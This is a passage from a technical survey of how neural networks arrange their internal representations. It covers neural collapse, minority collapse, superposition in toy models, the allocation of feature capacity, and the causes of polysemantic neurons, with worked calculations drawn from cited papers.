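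Jiang, Qu and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier with 100 classes and a ten-dimensional last layer. The smallest distance came close to its optimum only at relatively low temperatures.

The theory doesn't determine which class gets which direction. With cats, dogs, cars and trucks in a plane, any assignment to the corners of a square has the same minimum loss if the hidden vectors can take any value. In all five training runs, cat and dog ended up next to each other, and forcing them to opposite corners reduced test accuracy from about 92 per cent to 90. The rest of the network evidently makes some assignments easier to learn than others, which a model of the last layer alone can't capture.

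The task can similarly affect how directions are arranged when there are plenty of dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) compares a simplex with a circle, a natural arrangement for numbers in clock arithmetic. For many classes, the circle's cross-entropy is higher by log I_0(1/τ), where I_0 is a Bessel function, which is 0.24 at τ = 1. The last layer's loss therefore can't explain why a network with enough dimensions for a simplex would settle on a circle.

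### Rare classes can merge

Equal angles also depend on equal class sizes. Hong and Ling proved that when class sizes differ, the minima of cross-entropy with weight decay still collapse the examples within each class to one point, but the angles between classes depend on their sizes. With one group of large classes and one of small classes, all the small classes share a single vector once the size ratio passes an exact threshold. This is called minority collapse, and it makes the small classes indistinguishable. If the ratio stays fixed while the number of examples grows, the minima approach a simplex again.

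The merging follows from the gradient. Each example of a common class pushes every rare class's vector along −h, and the pushes are equal if the rare classes have equal predicted probabilities. Only the rare classes' own examples can pull their vectors apart, while weight decay shrinks any difference. The difference between two rare classes' vectors acts like a weak mode in a linear network, which weight decay eliminates. Hong and Ling report that, for squared error, the threshold follows essentially from this kind of cut-off. *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) gives the corresponding threshold for hidden vectors that have passed through a ReLU, and shows that strong enough weight decay reduces all the vectors to zero.

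Contrastive losses, which train a network to give similar vectors to examples of the same class and different vectors to examples of different classes, have the same problem. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that under InfoNCE, a common contrastive loss, equally rare classes merge whenever the majority class makes up at least 92.92 per cent of the data, regardless of the number of classes.

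Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, proved that merging can be avoided by averaging the loss within each class before averaging over classes, with all vectors fixed at length one. The minima then form a simplex whatever the class sizes, provided every class has at least one example. Classes with no examples share one vector, orthogonal to those of all other classes.

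Token frequencies in a language model's training data are extremely unbalanced, so the vectors of rare tokens could merge in the same way. But these theorems describe minima with free hidden vectors, and a language model may be far from any minimum when training ends. The optimiser also affects rare tokens during training. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) notes that the gradient on a rare token's score is small and positive at almost every step, but large and negative when the token occurs. Adam and similar optimisers divide each step by a running average of past gradient sizes. This average is largest just after the token occurs and decays until it occurs again, which distorts the balance between the two kinds of update and changes the token's predicted probability.

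Such optimisers can also shift all the token vectors together. Plain gradient descent keeps the mean token vector fixed, because the quantities p_j − y_j, where y_j is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others, sum to zero over the vocabulary, but Adam does not. The shift changes the cosines between token vectors, though it doesn't affect predictions if the output layer has its own weights. For example, adding (−2, −2) to the orthogonal vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (−1, −2) and (−2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. A high cosine between two token vectors may therefore reflect a shift common to the whole vocabulary. Subtracting the mean token vector before computing cosines removes this shift.

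### Shared meaning appears first

Language models represent similarities in meaning, which equally spaced class directions would not capture. One explanation for the difference is that several words can follow the same context. According to *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), contexts followed by similar sets of words become more aligned during training, regardless of how frequent each word is. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* relates the resulting directions to the singular vectors of a matrix that records which words follow which contexts.

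But most long contexts occur only once, with a single next word. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this case with small transformers, the architecture behind language models. Each of 800 inputs described a colour and a shape and had one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels didn't indicate that a red circle and a red square had anything in common. Yet after 30 passes through the data, the hidden vectors had grouped by shared colour and shape. By 10,000 passes they had moved towards a simplex, in which vectors for different labels are all equally far apart, whether or not they share a colour or shape. The largest models showed both stages most clearly, so a lack of dimensions doesn't explain the early grouping.

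Zhao and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a much simpler model, which adds up one vector per input word and rescales the sum to length one. They proved that the first step of gradient descent tends to group inputs by shared words, and that any global minimum is a simplex. In two more language-like tasks, the grouping again appeared early and weakened later, but traces of it remained. Language models typically see most of their data only once, so they may never get past the early stage, though Zhao and colleagues leave that question open.

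### Softmax and linear representations

Cross-entropy may also influence whether a concept has its own direction. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models the world as a set of binary concepts, such as male or female and royal or not. Each combination of values corresponds to a different token, and a context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. A concept has a linear representation if changing it always moves the token vector in the same direction, so that "king" minus "queen" is parallel to "man" minus "woman".

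Part of the argument assumes that the model has learned the right probabilities. Under softmax, the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is f · (g_1 − g_2), where f is the context's vector and g_1 and g_2 are the tokens' vectors. If gender is independent of all other concepts, this ratio must be the same for king and queen as for man and woman in any context that leaves gender open. The vectors g_king − g_queen and g_man − g_woman therefore have the same dot product with every such context's f, and can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of those context vectors.

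The other part concerns the path of training and doesn't need independent concepts. If a context makes the gender clear, one token in each pair is impossible, and the model can approach a probability of zero only by making the dot product ever larger. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues isolated this part of the problem, with the loss

Σ (e^(−Δ · f_1) + e^(Δ · f_0))

where Δ is the difference vector of a pair, f_1 and f_0 are the vectors of contexts that fix the concept one way or the other, and the sum runs over pairs. If the context vectors stay fixed, the same two vectors drive every Δ. Each Δ grows without limit while its random starting value stays the same size, so all of them converge to one direction. If the context vectors train as well, f_1 − f_0 converges to that direction too, but the proof assumes that all the vectors start orthogonal and equally long.

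In simulations with three to seven concepts and one dimension per concept, difference vectors for the same concept had average cosines of 0.97 or more. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* also reports that in Meta's open language model LLaMA-2, vectors for the same concept were partly aligned and vectors for different concepts were almost orthogonal. The partial alignment is the better evidence, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal anyway. The assumption that every combination of concepts has its own token is far from true of real vocabularies.

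### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Measuring the gradient at a different point can change which features grow first. Sharpness-aware minimisation moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss, measures the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. The aim is to find solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, analysed this method for diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient is the product of two trained weights. They used logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, and a single training example with features of sizes μ_j. If both layers start with the same positive weights w_j, then after a change of time scale each coefficient grows at the relative rate

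2μ_j (1 − ρμ_j/n), with n = √(2 Σ_i μ_i² w_i²)

Ordinary gradient descent is the case ρ = 0, where the largest feature always grows fastest. With ρ > 0, the uphill step reduces the weights of large features the most, which slows their growth. For features of sizes 1 and 2, with ρ = 1 and both weights at 0.7, n is 2.2, and the small feature grows at a rate of 1.1 and the large one at 0.4, compared with 2 and 4 under ordinary gradient descent. The large feature grows faster than the small one once n exceeds 3. If the weights start below about 0.32, they shrink to zero and the network learns nothing.

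This reversal occurs during training, but if the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle into a direction, that direction is the same as for gradient descent. The reversal also requires the factorisation, because with a single layer of weights the two methods follow the same path on this example. In a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, heat maps showed relatively more emphasis on faint and background pixels than with gradient descent, which fits the theory qualitatively. As with other results on diagonal networks, the theory covers the order in which features grow but not the angles between them.

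## More features than dimensions: the toy model of superposition (2022)

A linear network with fewer hidden dimensions than features learns the strongest features and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues showed that adding a single ReLU at the output lets the network learn more features than it has hidden dimensions, provided the features are sparse. The feature directions in this toy model of superposition still repel each other, as they do in linear networks, but there are now too many for every pair to be at right angles.

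### The model

The model compresses n features into m hidden dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = W x

x̂ = ReLU(W^T h + b)

Column w_i of W is the direction of feature i. The decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so w_i is also used to read the feature out. Any overlap between w_i and w_j therefore makes each feature interfere with the other's output. The bias b is a trained constant for each output. It lets the model output the average value of a feature it doesn't represent, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference.

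Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features are independent. It is convenient to work with the density p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active. The loss is the average of

Σ_i q_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

where the importance q_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Elhage and colleagues first trained models with 20 features and five hidden dimensions. Each feature was 30 per cent less important than the one before. A version without the ReLU learned the five most important features at every level of sparsity, and so did the ReLU model when all features were always active. As the features became sparser, the ReLU model represented more of them. It began by giving pairs of less important features opposite directions, and at high sparsity every feature shared its dimensions with others. The results were similar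 with 80 features and 20 dimensions.

Because the hidden layer is linear and can be rotated freely, these results describe the angles between feature directions but don't show whether individual neurons specialise.

### Feature benefit and interference

Without the ReLU, and once the bias has absorbed the average of each feature, the loss is proportional to

Σ_i q_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} q_j (w_i · w_j)²

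Elhage and colleagues call the first sum feature benefit, because it falls as the model represents more features, and call the second interference. If all features are equally important, the expression is ||I − W^T W||², the loss of the single-matrix network in which growth and repulsion are easiest to see. The gradient of the interference sum is the repulsion between features. With enough dimensions, repulsion can reduce this sum to zero while every direction keeps length one. When n > m, the squared overlaps of n unit-length directions add up to at least n(n − m)/m, so some interference remains.

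A linear network gains nothing by accepting that interference. The loss is n when all weights are zero, and each nonzero eigenvalue λ of W^T W lowers it by 2λ − λ², which is at most 1. W^T W has at most m such eigenvalues, so m dimensions can bring the loss down to n − m at best, however many features share them.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) use this limit as a baseline for a close variant of the toy model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. The best linear network and the best network without superposition both lower the loss by an amount of order pm. If the network uses the cube, the inputs are very sparse and there are more than m³ features, superposition can lower the loss by an amount of order pm³. Cubing turns an overlap of 0.1 into 0.001, so this network can tolerate many small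 overlaps of either sign.

A ReLU removes negative interference instead. When features are sparse, most inputs contain no active feature or only one, so inputs with a single active feature dominate the trade-off. If that feature has value 1, the loss summed over all choices of feature is

Σ_i q_i (1 − ReLU(|w_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} q_j ReLU(w_i · w_j + b_j)²

With zero biases, an overlap costs something only if it is positive. For equally important features, gradient flow on a quarter of this loss gives

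dw_i/dt = (1 − |w_i|²) w_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j) w_j

The only difference from the linear equation is the ReLU around the overlap, which makes repulsion one-sided. Two directions are still pushed apart when the angle between them is acute, but they are no longer pulled together when it is obtuse. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but for four if no two of them may form an acute angle.

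### Three features in a plane

Take three directions of length one at 120° to each other, with zero biases. Every pair has an overlap of −0.5.

| Feature values | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

Reconstruction is exact with one active feature. With two, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, because each loses half of the other's value.

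The linear network makes an error even in the first row, where the two readouts of −0.5 give a squared error of 0.5. Shortening the directions to their best length of 0.82 only lowers its loss to what it would be if the network dropped the third feature, so it gains nothing from the third direction.

In the ReLU model, whether dropping a feature or using superposition gives the lower loss depends on how often features are active together. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, so the expected loss is roughly proportional to p. Superposition causes an error only when two features are active together, so its expected loss is roughly proportional to p². For equally important features with unit-length directions, the averages are as follows.

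| Arrangement | Expected loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, one dropped | p/3 − p²/4 | 0.031 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| Three at 120° | 3p²/8 + p³/8 | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.500 |
| Two opposite, one at right angles to both | p²/3 | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

At a density of 0.1, either form of superposition reduces the loss by a factor of eight or more. If every feature is always active, dropping one gives the lowest loss.

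In this calculation, an opposite pair plus a separate direction has a slightly lower loss than the equilateral triangle, which Elhage and colleagues describe as the optimal arrangement for three equal features. The triangle has the smallest total squared overlap, but the ReLU limits the damage from a large negative overlap, which can reduce an active feature's readout to zero but no further. Adjusting the lengths and biases doesn't change this ranking when features are sparse enough, because any length other than one causes errors on the much more common inputs with a single active feature.

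### A phase diagram

To find out when a feature gets its own dimension, Elhage and colleagues reduced the model to two features and one hidden dimension. This model can represent only the first feature, only the second, or both, in the opposite directions 1 and −1. They varied the density from 1 to 0.01 and the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and trained ten models for each combination.

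The boundaries between these outcomes follow from the expected losses. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second r. Dropping the second costs r(p/3 − p²/4), and using opposite directions costs (1 + r)p²/6. Comparing these, and doing the same for dropping the first feature, shows that superposition has the lowest loss of the three when

2p/(4 − 5p) < r < (4 − 5p)/(2p)

| Density p | Range of r that favours superposition |
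|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 to 198 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 to 17.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| Above 0.57 | None |

The best weights jump from one solution to another at these boundaries. The trained models showed the same kind of abrupt change, which Elhage and colleagues compare to a phase change in physics. They found similar boundaries for three features in two dimensions.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the whole loss surface for two features in one dimension, leaving out the biases. He found a further solution for dense, important features, in which both weights are about 0.71 and the model outputs a blend of the two features. When both features are equally important and always active, the blend has a loss of 0.083, compared with 0.333 for dropping a feature. Adding a bias would lower the loss for dropping a feature to 0.083 too, so part of the blend's advantage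 comes from leaving the biases out. McGrath also found combinations of sparsity and importance with two separate minima, so training can end in the worse one.

### Polygons and fractions of a dimension

Larger models produced more varied arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature received:

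D_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls D_i the feature's dimensionality. The sum includes j = i, so a feature orthogonal to all the others has D_i = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and with three features at 120° to each other, each has D_i = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

As they varied the sparsity, the values clustered at a few fractions, each matching a regular or nearly regular shape:

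| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A model with many dimensions combines several such shapes in orthogonal subspaces, so each feature interferes with only a few others. Opposite pairs were the most common arrangement over a wide range of sparsity levels. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their model.

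In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so some interference is positive and the ReLU can't remove it. The model compensates with negative biases and longer feature vectors. If one of five features in a plane becomes rarer than the others, the pentagon first deforms to give it less room. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer, the best arrangement is two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent often failed to find this arrangement, so Elhage and colleagues had to train each model several times and keep the best.

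A space can hold many more nearly orthogonal directions than the model can use. Elhage and colleagues adapted a bound from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, which implies that the number of recoverable features is at most proportional to m/(−p log p). This bound is linear in the number of dimensions, m, and the factor 1/(−p log p) grows as features become sparser. Later experiments with the same model, in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), use up to 65,536 features and 16,384 dimensions.

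The fractions also appear during training. In a model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped between values, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at each jump. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models contain many such jumps, each too small to see.

These jumps can rearrange features that the toy model already represents, whereas each step in a linear network's staircase adds a new mode. Superposition can also remove the strict order of learning. According to *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a student network without superposition learned its features in order of importance and had reached only about 400 of 1,024 midway through training. With superposition, it learned all 1,024 in parallel, which gave it a lower loss at that stage.

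### Allocating capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) treated each feature's fraction of a dimension, D_i, as a scarce resource, which they called the feature's capacity in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. Each capacity lies between 0 and 1, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m.

The best allocation of capacity equalises marginal returns across all features that get a fractional share of a dimension. If a little more capacity for feature A would lower the loss by more than taking the same amount from feature B would raise it, moving capacity from B to A improves the model. At the optimum, no such move is left. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal return is still above the common level at a capacity of 1, and no capacity if its return is below that level even at a capacity of 0.

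Splitting a dimension between features can be the best allocation when each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the one before. If each increase helps more, the best allocation gives every feature either a whole dimension or none.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a model that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ v_i x_i², with too few squaring neurons. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and k is the average of x_i⁴. Sparse features have large k because they are usually zero and occasionally large. The expected loss is

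(k − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

At k = 3, the value for a bell curve, both sums have a weight of 2, so the loss is the same as a linear network's and sharing dimensions has no advantage. Greater sparsity multiplies the feature benefit but leaves the interference term unchanged, so the same repulsion has to balance stronger growth.

The best capacity for a feature is

C_i = ((k − 1) v_i/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

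cut off at 0 and 1, with λ chosen so that the capacities add up to m. For example, take four features with importances 4, 1, 1 and 0.1 in two dimensions. If each is active a tenth of the time, with values spread evenly around zero, k is 18. The most important feature then gets a whole dimension, the next two get half a dimension each, and the last gets nothing. If k is below 3, the first feature and one of the next two get a dimension each.

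This account explains why features in the model of Elhage and colleagues are often either absent or fully represented. The squaring model divides capacity more smoothly than theirs, which has a large region where capacity stays near 1/2. Scherlis and colleagues trace the difference to the way each model groups its features. They proved that whenever the capacities add up to exactly m, the features fall into mutually orthogonal blocks, and every direction in a block's subspace receives the same total squared weight. Small blocks, such as opposite pairs, restrict how the model can divide capacity but let it scale the directions in each block independently, whereas one large block allows any division but ties each feature's length to its capacity.

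### Which polygons training reaches

Training does not necessarily find the best arrangement. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied six features in a plane in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. They derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that the gradient is zero at several arrangements in which features form a regular polygon and any remaining features are left out.

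| Arrangement | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, one feature left out | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, with a positive bias for the missing feature | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

A square that leaves out two features has no interference, but each missing feature adds 0.056 to the loss, for a total of 0.111. The pentagon represents one more feature, but has errors of 0.013 on the five it keeps. The positive bias in the second row makes the model always output the missing feature's average value, 1/12.

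The learning coefficient measures how precisely an arrangement determines the weights. In these cases it is half the number of independent directions in which changing the weights raises the loss. The hexagon fixes two more weights and one more bias than the plain pentagon, so its coefficient is 1.5 higher.

A Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, given N training examples, rather than following a training path. A region with loss L and learning coefficient λ is more probable when NL + λ log N is small. With few examples, the second term matters more, which favours simpler arrangements. As N grows, the loss term matters more. Chen and colleagues predicted that the more probable arrangement would change from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and in numerical sampling it changed between 600 and 700.

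Stochastic gradient descent behaved differently. Chen and colleagues started some runs close to a square and others from weights sampled by the Bayesian method with 100 examples. The loss plateaued at values matching the polygons, as in saddle-to-saddle learning. Training moved from variants of the square to the pentagon, then to the pentagon with a positive bias. They never saw it move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon has a lower loss, and they suggest that this step may be possible but very unlikely. Because they chose the starting points to make transitions visible, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary random starts reach the hexagon.

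They also propose that every transition seen in training has a Bayesian counterpart, in which the posterior shifts between the same two arrangements as N grows. Most of the transitions they observed fit this hypothesis, but the analysis was inconclusive for two. Not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training, since the step from pentagon to hexagon was not seen there.

### Reading the geometry from eigenvalues

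Pairwise overlaps become hard to interpret when there are hundreds of features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (February 2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use the m × m matrix

F = W W^T = w_1 w_1^T + w_2 w_2^T + …

known as the frame operator. It doesn't depend on how anyone numbers the features, and its eigenvalues measure how much squared length the features put into each part of the hidden space.

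Their example has five features in three dimensions: rock, paper and scissors at 120° in a plane, and heads and tails in opposite directions along the remaining axis. F has eigenvalue 1.5 in the plane and 2 along the axis. The denominator of D_i equals w_i^T F w_i, so a feature of length one in a single eigenspace has D_i = 1/λ. This gives 2/3 for rock and 1/2 for heads.

Ivanov and colleagues proved that if the dimensionalities add up to m, each feature must lie within a single eigenspace of F. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, D_i is never larger than w_i^T F^(−1) w_i, which always adds up to m over all features. If the D_i also add up to m, the two quantities must be equal for every feature, which requires each w_i to be an eigenvector of F. Features in different eigenspaces are orthogonal, and those within one eigenspace form a tight frame, a set of vectors spread evenly in every direction.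 This is the block structure of Scherlis and colleagues in another form. The spectral version adds a way to recognise particular shapes and a measure of how far each feature is from fitting into one eigenspace.

To test the premise, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. The dimensionalities added up to nearly m throughout, falling slightly short at high sparsity. In the narrowest models this is weak evidence that training organised the features, because random directions of equal length would give a total of about nm/(n + m − 1). That is 98.6 per cent of the maximum for 16 dimensions, but only 67 per cent for 512. The training equations imply that tight frames are resting points when all features are equally sparse. That training generally ends at them is still a hypothesis, and Ivanov and colleagues have checked the premise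 only in toy models.

### Do separation and superposition conflict?

The frame operator also shows how closely the two are related. In the linear single-matrix network, growth and repulsion combine into one expression:

dw_i/dt = (I − F) w_i

Training stops when F acts as the identity on every feature direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as features and the directions are independent, they must then be orthogonal and have length one. Three features in a plane can instead form the triangle with lengths of 0.82, for which F has eigenvalue 1. The ReLU removes the repulsion between directions at obtuse angles, so the lengths can grow to one and the eigenvalue to 1.5. In each case, the directions move apart to reduce interference, but the cases differ in how much room the directions have and which overlaps the loss penalises.

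For independent features, then, superposition doesn't require a force that pulls directions together. The benefit of representing each feature, weighted by its sparsity and importance, determines how many directions the model has to fit in, and repulsion arranges them. The ReLU removes some of the pressure towards right angles. Two features at 150° interfere only when both are active, so only the rarer inputs that contain both push them back towards 90°. If two features are almost never active together, their directions can stay far from a right angle for a long time, even in a space with room for both.

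When features are correlated, however, an overlap between their directions can improve the reconstruction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy model on 12 features whose correlations followed a circle, like those of the months of the year. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the directions also formed a circle, with correlated features next to each other, as in a linear network. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were orthogonal.

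Prieto and colleagues also trained the model to record which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay restored them. Using the correlations between features takes a total squared weight of about m, the number of dimensions, while giving every feature a direction of length one takes about n, the number of features. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the clusters. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

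The clusters are consistent with the linear theory, in which repulsion acts between modes. Correlated words are mixtures of shared modes, so their directions can overlap even when the modes are orthogonal, as the directions for the canary and the salmon do. Two words may have similar directions because they share a limited number of dimensions or because the model uses their tendency to occur together, and we can't tell which from the angle alone.

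## Why neurons share features even when there is room (2022 to 2026)

In the toy model of superposition, features share dimensions because there are more features than dimensions. Neurons also share features in networks with at least one neuron per feature. Such a network could always give each feature its own neuron, but other arrangements can have the same loss, and training may reach one of those instead.

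### Equal losses, different neurons

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, gave a network plenty of neurons and counted how many responded to only one feature. They took 512 sparse features, with about eight active in a typical example, and compressed them into 64 numbers with a fixed random projection. The network had to recover the features from those numbers with a single layer of ReLU neurons. The compression made the features overlap in the input, and adding neurons did not change this. Jermyn and colleagues counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 per cent of its total response to the features presented one at a time.

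With 1,024 neurons, or two per feature, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, while the neurons for the other four fell just short of the threshold. The second neuron helped the network distinguish a real feature from interference caused by the compression.

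The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which stopped weak interference from activating them, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1, so that no neuron was active at first. Weight decay on the biases then slowly raised them until neurons began to respond. This made the networks mostly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss. However, 65 polysemantic neurons remained, close to the number of input dimensions. There were 33 in networks with 32 input dimensions and 130 in those with 128. This sharing was useful because the neurons together computed a linear correction to the output.

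Adding neurons lowered the loss until there were more neurons than features, and made little difference after that. The number of monosemantic neurons kept rising, but their share of all neurons peaked when the network had as many neurons as features, perhaps because the largest networks needed longer training. Starting with negative biases slightly increased the loss in networks with 256 to 512 neurons and reduced it in larger ones. Giving each feature its own neuron therefore seems to be a good solution when there is room, but training from ordinary starting weights doesn't reliably reach it.

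The tie in loss also depends on the task. When networks had to compute the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic ones had lower losses.

### How one neuron wins a feature

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed how random starting weights can lead two features to share a neuron even when other neurons are free, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Their earlier forum post, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a variant of the toy model with n features, m ≥ n hidden neurons and no biases. Every training example has exactly one active feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the absolute values in the hidden layer.

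When only feature i is active, the hidden vector is its direction w_i. The loss is therefore

L = Σ_i [ (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j)² + λ Σ_k |w_ik| ]

where w_ik is the weight between feature i and neuron k. Apart from constant factors, gradient flow gives

dw_i/dt = (1 − |w_i|²) w_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(w_i · w_j) w_j − λ sign(w_i)

The first term is the feature benefit, which increases each direction's length towards one. The second is interference, the same one-sided repulsion as in the original toy model. The third comes from the penalty, which pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, whatever its size.

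The penalty also favours directions that align with individual neurons. A direction of length one incurs a penalty of λ if it lies along a single neuron's axis, but λ√m if it is spread evenly over all m neurons. Without the penalty, the hidden layer could rotate freely, and nearly every neuron would respond a little to every feature.

Leaving interference aside, a nonzero weight changes in size at the rate

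d|w_ik|/dt = (1 − |w_i|²) (|w_ik| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − |w_i|²)

Weights above the threshold θ grow and those below it shrink. The length of w_i changes slowly, so growth and penalty nearly balance, and the threshold is then approximately

θ ≈ Σ_k w_ik² / Σ_k |w_ik|

This is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. For weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.93/1.5 = 0.62, so only the first weight grows. As the small weights disappear, the average rises and the next smallest falls below it, until only one neuron is left.

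The number of neurons still responding to a feature falls roughly as 1/(λt)². Lecomte and colleagues ran a simulation without interference, using 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, for which the formula gives about 100 remaining neurons at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000.

The winner is usually the neuron with the largest starting weight for that feature. Nothing in this process prevents two features from having the same winner.

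### Harmless and harmful collisions

Interference is weak at the start because random directions overlap by only about 1/√m. Repulsion also shrinks the positive overlaps exponentially. Interference becomes important later, when two features have large weights on the same neuron and no other neuron in common.

If the two weights have the same sign, the overlap is positive and repulsion shrinks both. With weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the overlap is 0.48. The larger weight shrinks at a rate of 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.29 and the smaller at 0.48 × 0.8 = 0.38, so the smaller one usually drops to zero, and sometimes both do. Another neuron then comes to represent the lost feature. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a malign collision.

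If the two features' weights have opposite signs, their overlap is negative and the ReLU at the output removes it. The features then don't repel each other, and they can share a neuron with weights near 1 and −1. This collision is benign because it doesn't increase the loss. But benign collisions are the ones that make trained neurons harder to interpret, since training resolves the malign ones. A third feature can't share the same neuron, because its weight would have the same sign as one of the other two.

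Sharing a neuron in this way gives exactly the same loss, including the penalty, as using two separate neurons. Ivanov and colleagues describe the result as a possible stable endpoint of training that is not strictly necessary for good performance.

### Counting the collisions

Each feature is equally likely to have its largest starting weight on any of the m neurons. Once the first feature has its neuron, the second has a 1/m chance of landing on the same one. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

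n(n − 1)/(2m)

About half of these have opposite signs, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). With 256 features, there are 32,640 pairs:

| Neurons | Expected colliding pairs | Expected shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 31.9 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8.0 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With 256 neurons for 256 features, 64 neurons would hold two features each, 128 would hold one each, and 64 would hold none. Even with 4,096 neurons, 16 for every feature, about four neurons would still be shared.

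Lecomte and colleagues trained the model with n = 256 features and m between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons scaled as n²/m, and the predicted factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. This agreement is encouraging because the derivation assumes that the neuron with the largest starting weight wins, and malign collisions can change the winner. The theory doesn't yet predict how often they do.

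This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples the number of pairs, while doubling the number of neurons only halves each pair's chance of colliding. To keep collisions rare, the width therefore has to grow with the square of the number of features. A model with 10,000 features would need about 25 million neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons down to one.

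*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar condition for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large set of directions for describing another network's hidden vectors. Its proof that training recovers n features assumes at least n² neurons. With that many neurons, there is a high probability that each feature has its own neuron that responds strongly to it and only weakly to the others at the start of training. The proof doesn't show that every sparse autoencoder needs this many neurons.

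Since chance causes the collisions, a change in training might undo them without so much extra width. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training further. Each copy might then take over one feature. But if the noise is independent for each feature, it will favour different copies for the two features only about half the time, so some neurons would need several attempts.

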